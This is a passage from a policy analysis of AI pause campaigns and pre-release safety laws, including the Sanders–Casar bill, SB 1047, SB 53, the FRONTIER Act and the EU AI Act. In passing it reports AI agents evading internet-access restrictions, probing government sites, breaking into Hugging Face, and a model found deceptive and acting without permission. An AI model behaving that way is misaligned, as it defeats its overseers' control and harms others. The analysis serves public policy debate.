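China's government rejected a slowdown too. After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, Reuters reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. A treaty would probably have to begin with such talks, but neither government has agreed to limit development.

A week after the UN speech, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord. Its terms include internal controls on models during training, a team to check those controls, and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The calls for a slowdown may have helped to produce the accord,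 which came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. If so, people who asked for slower development got a promise of safer development instead.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force Trump set up in October, drew the same distinction. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he argues against a general slowdown but says that companies must test their products before release and that the government should be able to verify their claims. An administration hostile to regulation thus accepted the principle behind a pre-release requirement, which supports Clare's political argument, but only for a mild requirement. One of Trump's executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

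### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

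OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools, until it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

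Both accounts link the September pause to incidents rather than campaigners, and the timing in August suggests the same. OpenAI had ignored the 2023 letter and three years of protests, then stopped some of its training within weeks of discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The pauses also covered the activities that had gone wrong, such as cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI made restarting depend on better security. A company giving in to campaigners would more likely have stopped training larger models and promised to wait for an agreement with its rivals.

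Campaigners may still have had some effect. The staff letter came out in July, so managers deciding how to respond to the break-in knew that some employees in the industry wanted a slower pace. Companies had also promised in earlier safety policies to stop if they couldn't keep a model safe, which made a pause an obvious option. A company that faced the same public pressure without an incident would be a useful comparison, but Google and Meta also had incidents that year.

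On 3 September, Sanders's office announced the coming bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their earlier promises. That was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just paused some of their training for weeks. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, so its pause had at most delayed the model slightly. The pauses are useful evidence for designing a law because they show that a company can stop training when it wants to, but they don't show that it would stop for long while its competitors continued.

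### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The third of its three main parts contains an approval regime much like the one Clare asked for.

| Part of the bill | What it would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence | Only if Congress repealed it |
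| Pause | Stop companies from training or modifying advanced AI systems, or deploying unreleased ones | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules |
| Approval regime | Make companies submit plans before development and get approval before public release | Only if Congress repealed it |

The ban would cover superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had narrowed the first half of this definition since their announcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, had included systems that only match people across "a broad range" of tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the same day that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general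 intelligence, so the earlier wording could have banned a model already on sale.

A ban on developing superintelligence would be hard to enforce because regulators would have to recognise it before it was finished. The sponsors responded to this problem with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. Casar described this part as a ban on any system with these traits. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as restrictions on certain systems, and the proposed department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The difference matters because, if a single trait were enough for a ban, the law could apply to models far short of superintelligence,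 such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's own staff had found to be deceptive.

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Salvador's *Certified Safe*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would apply even to new models trained with half the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

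A modern data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The secretary of the new department could adjust the threshold each year.

Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Fine-tuning is further training to change how an existing model behaves, including to correct faults. Taken literally, the rule could stop a company from repairing a dangerous flaw in a model people were already using, unless the repair counted as removing a dangerous capability.

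The condition for ending the pause is also unusual. The government would have to hire people and write rules, but no one would have to show that AI is safe. How long this takes would depend largely on the president. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies had joined by the following March, but those agencies already existed. A new AI department would have to find scarce specialists, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while an opponent could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules.

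**The approval regime.** After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would monitor systems at every stage and could order a company to disconnect one from the internet or disable it. This goes further than a check at release, because officials could intervene while staff were still testing a model or using it internally.

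But the sponsors let the department set the safety standard, and if no company could meet it, the pause would in effect continue. Campaigners would therefore get a pause and an approval regime from the bill, but would still have to argue later about what counts as proof of safety.

Certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their right to operate and forfeit assets, including intellectual property. The government would also have to seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them.

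The bill has some support inside the AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which favours a deal with China to end reckless competition, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and said it wanted "a more measured approach". Even a group that shares the sponsors' fears can evidently find a pause too much, at least when the same bill includes a permanent ban.

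### Two objections to a pause

Kupor said that other countries would keep improving AI if the United States slowed down. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and Hassabis and Amodei had made their support depend on what others did.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause and how fast Chinese developers could progress without new American models. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pauses for 18 months. If Chinese developers continued at their usual speed, they would finish 12 months ahead. If they worked at a third of that speed, because they had fewer chips and no new American models to learn from, they would only draw level. A three-month pause would leave the United States ahead at either speed. The bill sets no maximum length for its pause, so the objection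 is harder to answer than it would be for a fixed six-month halt.

The sponsors' partial answer is export controls, which they list among the ways to stop superintelligence abroad. The Trump administration has been less consistent about the race with China than its speeches suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Tighter limits on chip exports would make a pause less risky, and many members of both parties already want them.

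Critics also argue that a pause would entrench the leading firms. Under the bill, companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released, while a smaller rival could not train a better one. When the pause ended, large companies could more easily pay for the lawyers and safety staff needed to get a charter. If the bill protected large companies from competition, it would conflict with Sanders's stated aim of taking power from a handful of them.

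However, the leading companies would lose a lot too. They spend heavily because they expect better models to bring in more money, and during a long pause their products would become easier to copy, especially abroad. A pause would probably protect them from new American competitors but make them less valuable overall. The risk of entrenchment seems greater in the approval regime, because that would be permanent, so it is also an objection to Clare's proposal.

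### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

But that result covers AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. Only the second voter has much reason to want a pause on training.

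Local votes suggest that utility bills mattered a good deal. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. The main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Unlike the White House accord or the companies' own pauses, these measures have legal force, and they might slow AI slightly by making data centres harder to build in some places. But developers can build elsewhere, and none of the measures requires anyone to show that a model is safe.

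Candidates who had called for a pause also won, but this is weak evidence that calling for one attracts voters. Sanders wasn't up for election, and 2026 was such a good year for Democrats that many would have won whatever they said about AI. A better test would compare the results of candidates who called for a pause with those of similar candidates who didn't. It would also have to separate calls to stop training models from calls to stop building data centres, since the second had become popular with politicians in both parties.

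After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Other Democrats have mostly promised investigations, including into AI companies, chip exports and data centres. Those investigations would give campaigners more hearings at which to argue for a pause, but would not commit the party to supporting one.

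The bill was still in committee in both houses after the election. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the Senate they would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will be about 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

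## The record of campaigns for pre-release requirements

By early December 2026, the campaign for safety requirements had achieved more than the campaign for a pause. Three American states had passed laws specific to frontier models, and the European Commission had gained the power to take a model off the European market. But none of these laws required a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it. In 2024, the governor of California vetoed the American bill that came closest to requiring this.

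### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Probably no model then on sale met both thresholds.

Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer couldn't do either. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers.

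SB 1047 would have let developers make their own assessments and release models without an official's approval. If the state disagreed with an assessment, the attorney general would have had to sue the developer and prove that the risk was unreasonable.

An earlier, stricter version would have created a state agency for frontier models and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener removed the agency, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and mostly limited fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. The new wording mattered because a developer that can't tell from the evidence whether its model is dangerous can't honestly give assurance that it's safe, but may still have taken all the care a court would expect.

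OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents argued that it would drive developers out of California and discourage companies from publishing model files, because the companies might be blamed for what other people did with the files. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, concluded that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

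Some pause supporters take the veto as proof that moderation doesn't help. Advocates had offered a fairly light bill, and most of the industry fought it as if it were a ban. If companies will resist any binding rule equally hard, advocates lose nothing by asking for more.

That argument is partly right. OpenAI and the others still opposed the bill after Wiener weakened it. But Anthropic changed its position when the text changed, so resistance depended somewhat on what the bill demanded. SB 1047 also passed both chambers and failed because the governor vetoed it, whereas the bill to pause frontier training never got out of committee.

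Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he thought a law based on a model's size would miss smaller, specialised models and might give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't defend a company's right to release a model it couldn't show to be safe. Clare seems to have been right that few politicians want to argue against safety requirements, but Newsom could oppose the bill without doing so, by praising its aim and rejecting its details.

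### What three states enacted

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its yearly audits.

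A developer can comply with SB 53 by accurately reporting that its model is risky, as long as its own safety framework allows the release. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require developers to pledge to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to do so less than two months after the law took effect.

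New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final law dropped the prohibition and copied much of California's SB 53, though it is stricter in some ways, such as its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

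Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Auditors can find out whether a company is doing what it promised, which a company's own report can't establish, but they don't decide whether the company may release a model. By September, Illinois was one of three states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

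The legislatures of California and New York both passed a duty not to release a dangerously risky model, and in both states the duty disappeared after the governor intervened. Governors may be harder to persuade than legislators because voters blame them if an industry leaves, although two cases aren't enough to be sure. In Virginia, the legislature itself weakened a different proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, early versions of SB 384 would have licensed organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, but the version that became law requires a commission to study the idea.

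Even these mild laws have powerful opponents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to look for ways to withhold funds from states with such laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Congress has protected the states so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

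### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most developed federal proposal as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different rules for companies of different sizes. The strictest apply to a developer that in the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

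Before training a new model, such a company would have to have a statement on file with the Commerce Department giving its name, addresses, main owners and contact details. This is the only filing it would need to be allowed to develop a model at all, and it contains nothing about safety. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which may be too small to matter to a company of that size.

The company would then follow its own published framework, which would have to meet minimum federal requirements. It would set its own risk thresholds, test the model against them, and decide for itself whether to use the model internally or release it. It would publish a risk report no later than the release. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework.

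The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, including risks from internal use. It would report at least every six months, but the company could still release a new model between reports. The company would choose its own verifier, but the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a client's protections turned out to be inadequate, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

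"Acceptable" has an unusual meaning in the bill. A company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 500. If companies released ten such models, each just under that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2%. A company can raise the limit by predicting larger benefits.

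Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

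The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order lasting 45 days and a final order lasting 90, so an initial halt could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

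The order could stop training, which a release rule could not, so in this respect the bill is closer to a conditional pause than to a pre-release requirement. But the government would have to produce evidence of an imminent danger. In the earlier example of 100 models, the 45 with inconclusive test results (40 safe and 5 dangerous) would all stay on the market under this rule.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, also thought the government needed ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. This is a serious gap, because a verifier could report for two years that a company's safeguards were inadequate, and the company could keep releasing models unless the danger became imminent.

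Other supporters thought the bill had improved during the summer. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal yet and praised its auditing provisions. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the June draft nor Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) mentions a power to suspend models. If the sponsors added that power between June and July, the bill got stronger as it developed, unlike the state bills.

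The bill had not become law by December. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

### Other attempts to give Washington a veto

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing their most advanced systems unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and other material on request, and could be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying.

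The bill makes cooperation a condition of release but sets no score that a model must reach, so a company could take part, get alarming results and release the model anyway. The results would mainly help Congress write permanent rules. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote after the Hugging Face break-in. The two senators wrote that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

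Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a different bill that September. It would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models for 45 days before release. That would have given outsiders enough time to run many tests. But access alone doesn't let a board refuse a release, and some of the problems that OpenAI found in its long-running model appeared only in use.

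Meanwhile, Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

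This came closer to Clare's proposal than the FRONTIER Act did, because a company might have to produce evidence whenever the Secretary asked. But "reasonable precautions" is a standard for the company's conduct, so a company could meet it without showing that the model was safe, as it could have under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. The senators never published a text, so nobody outside the talks could say how much evidence would be enough.

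By the end of September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying he was frustrated and the committee couldn't act before the election. He had called the warnings about AI "scary stuff" on television earlier that month, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, but his sympathy for the aim, like Newsom's, did not produce a law.

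Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived one of the duties California had dropped. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, WLRN reported. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A shutdown might limit the damage from an accident, but it would do less against a model that had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control. The act also would not prevent any model from being released.

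### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act, including testing, public reports, regular outside evaluation, and a 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent danger. The framework on which Anthropic based the draft would apply the rules only to developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

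The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

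Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies had disclosed did that much harm. The law could still have applied to them, because its threshold concerns future risk. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the department could have argued that the same agents might cause far more damage next time. OpenAI would have replied that it had already contained them, and a judge with little technical knowledge would have had to decide who was right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could at least issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

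The White House accord of 29 September has much weaker terms and gives no court or agency the power to stop a release. An executive order in June had already set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share certain models with the government before release, so that officials could check them for threats to national security and cybersecurity. Officials' findings might persuade a company to wait, but a company can also decline to share its model, and it is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result.

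### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest Western law now in force. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will, which may be well before release.

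The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

European developers still don't need permission to release a model. They have to assess its risks, but to take it off the market, the Commission must give reasons that would survive a court challenge. The law also does little about models that a company uses only in its own laboratory or sells only outside Europe.

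A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report explaining why, which is close to a safety case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the law.

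China requires approval before a chatbot reaches the public. Under rules from 2023, companies offering services that might influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard published in 2024 set numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse.

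Hundreds of services have registered under China's requirement, so it has not halted Chinese AI. Companies can meet it because most of it concerns things that are easy to measure, above all whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political content. It wasn't written to detect a model that might escape control, and it doesn't cover models that companies use only for research or internally. China's experience shows that a government can run an approval regime for AI if it sets achievable tests, but it offers little evidence that anyone could run one for catastrophic risks.

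### Who has to prove what

| Measure | Who bears the burden of proof | Stage | What can be stopped, and by whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chatbot rules | Developer, mainly on content | Before public release | Public launch, by the internet regulator | Law |
| SB 1047, California | Developer had to assess risk; state had to prove a violation | Before training, internal use and release | Use or release, by a court | Vetoed in 2024 |
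| SB 53, California | State, to prove a violation | By release, then continuing | No power to stop a model as unsafe | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | State, to prove a violation | By release, then continuing | No power to stop a model as unsafe | Law from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | State, to prove a violation | By release, plus regular audits | No power to stop a model as unsafe | Law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer must cooperate, with no pass mark | Before release | Release by companies that don't take part, under federal law | Not law |
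| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Any, including training and internal use | Development, use or release, by the Secretary for limited periods | Not law; being rewritten |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developer for its precautions; undecided for blocking | Mainly release | Release, by the government, with court review | No published text |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Release or use | Release or use, by a federal judge | Not law |
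| White House accord | Nobody | Training and evaluation | Nothing | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Developer must assess risk; Commission must justify a restriction | Mainly when the model goes on sale | Sale in the EU, through the Commission | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 |

### Progress or dilution

Campaigns for requirements have arguably made more progress than campaigns for a pause. No legislature has enacted a pause of any length, but advocates have won two of the items on Clare's list: public risk reports in three states and independent audits in one. Several of the federal proposals include both.

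But these are the weaker items on the list. No American legislature has enacted anything like the planning system Clare wanted. The Sanders–Casar bill includes an approval regime, but also a pause and a ban. The comparison between the two campaigns is therefore a bit unfair to the pause. Advocates who asked companies to disclose their plans for pausing might have done as well as those who asked them to disclose safety tests.

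The second reading is that requirements advance only after losing the part that would act like a pause. California and New York fit this reading well, because in both states the law that passed was the one without a duty to hold back a dangerous model.

Developments in 2026 fit that pattern less well. Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a training run, whereas SB 1047 had not made anyone responsible for approving or halting one. The new version that Trahan was preparing would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. After the Hugging Face break-in, proposals in Congress mostly became stronger, but none became law.

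The burden of proof has changed much less than the other provisions. Legislators have been willing to require reports, bring in auditors, and lately consider emergency powers, but nearly every proposal allows a model to go on sale when its test results are inconclusive. Results for frontier models usually are inconclusive, so this rule probably matters more than the other provisions. An advocate who wants Clare's policy should ask what happens under any compromise when neither side can prove its case.

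Mild laws could still lead to stricter ones, as they did with American medicines and English planning. Reports and audits would give legislators evidence they now lack, and would train inspectors who could later work for an approval regime. Several people who want stricter laws will be in the next Congress, including Wiener, who won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring expect him to push for independently verified safety standards, which SB 53 doesn't contain.

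Federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, could prevent this. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, auditing and incidents. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". The Senate negotiators and Anthropic also proposed overriding some state laws.

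If Congress preempted the states with a weak law, advocates could seek a stronger one only from Congress. In the version Lau and colleagues describe, Trahan would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so California or Illinois could go further. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. He may object to other parts of them, but if preemption is the reason, Republican support would require accepting a limit on how strict the rules can become.

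The federal record gives little support to the claim that requirements are easy to win. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. They were opposing audits, disclosure and emergency powers, which are all milder than Clare's proposal. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they would still need Republican votes to override a veto.

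### What industry support shows

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large AI developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party auditing. He thought Congress could move quickly where they agreed. The developers' support is good evidence that companies can comply. Leading developers already published safety frameworks and reports on new models before SB 53 required them to, so there was no reason to fear that the law would become a de facto moratorium.

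For the same reason, the support suggests that the law won't change much. Turning a habit into a legal duty has some value, because a company under pressure from a rival can no longer quietly stop publishing. But the Future of Life Institute and the pause campaigns wanted to change what companies build and when they release it, and the law leaves those decisions to the companies.

Companies may have other reasons to support regulation. One national law is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and a company may accept a moderate bill to head off a severe one. The high thresholds would exempt most small companies from the expensive duties, so large companies are less likely to support these rules as a way to burden smaller competitors, a motive critics often suspect.

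The proposals would have applied differently to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled after its tests found that the model was deceptive and acted without permission. If OpenAI had released it, SB 53 would have required the company to report the test results. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have let the government intervene only if officials could show a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would have been hard to show from those results. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to assess that risk before release and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable, though the state would still have had to prove any violation in court. Clare's rule would have required OpenAI to withhold the model until it could show a regulator that the deception had stopped or explain why it was harmless.
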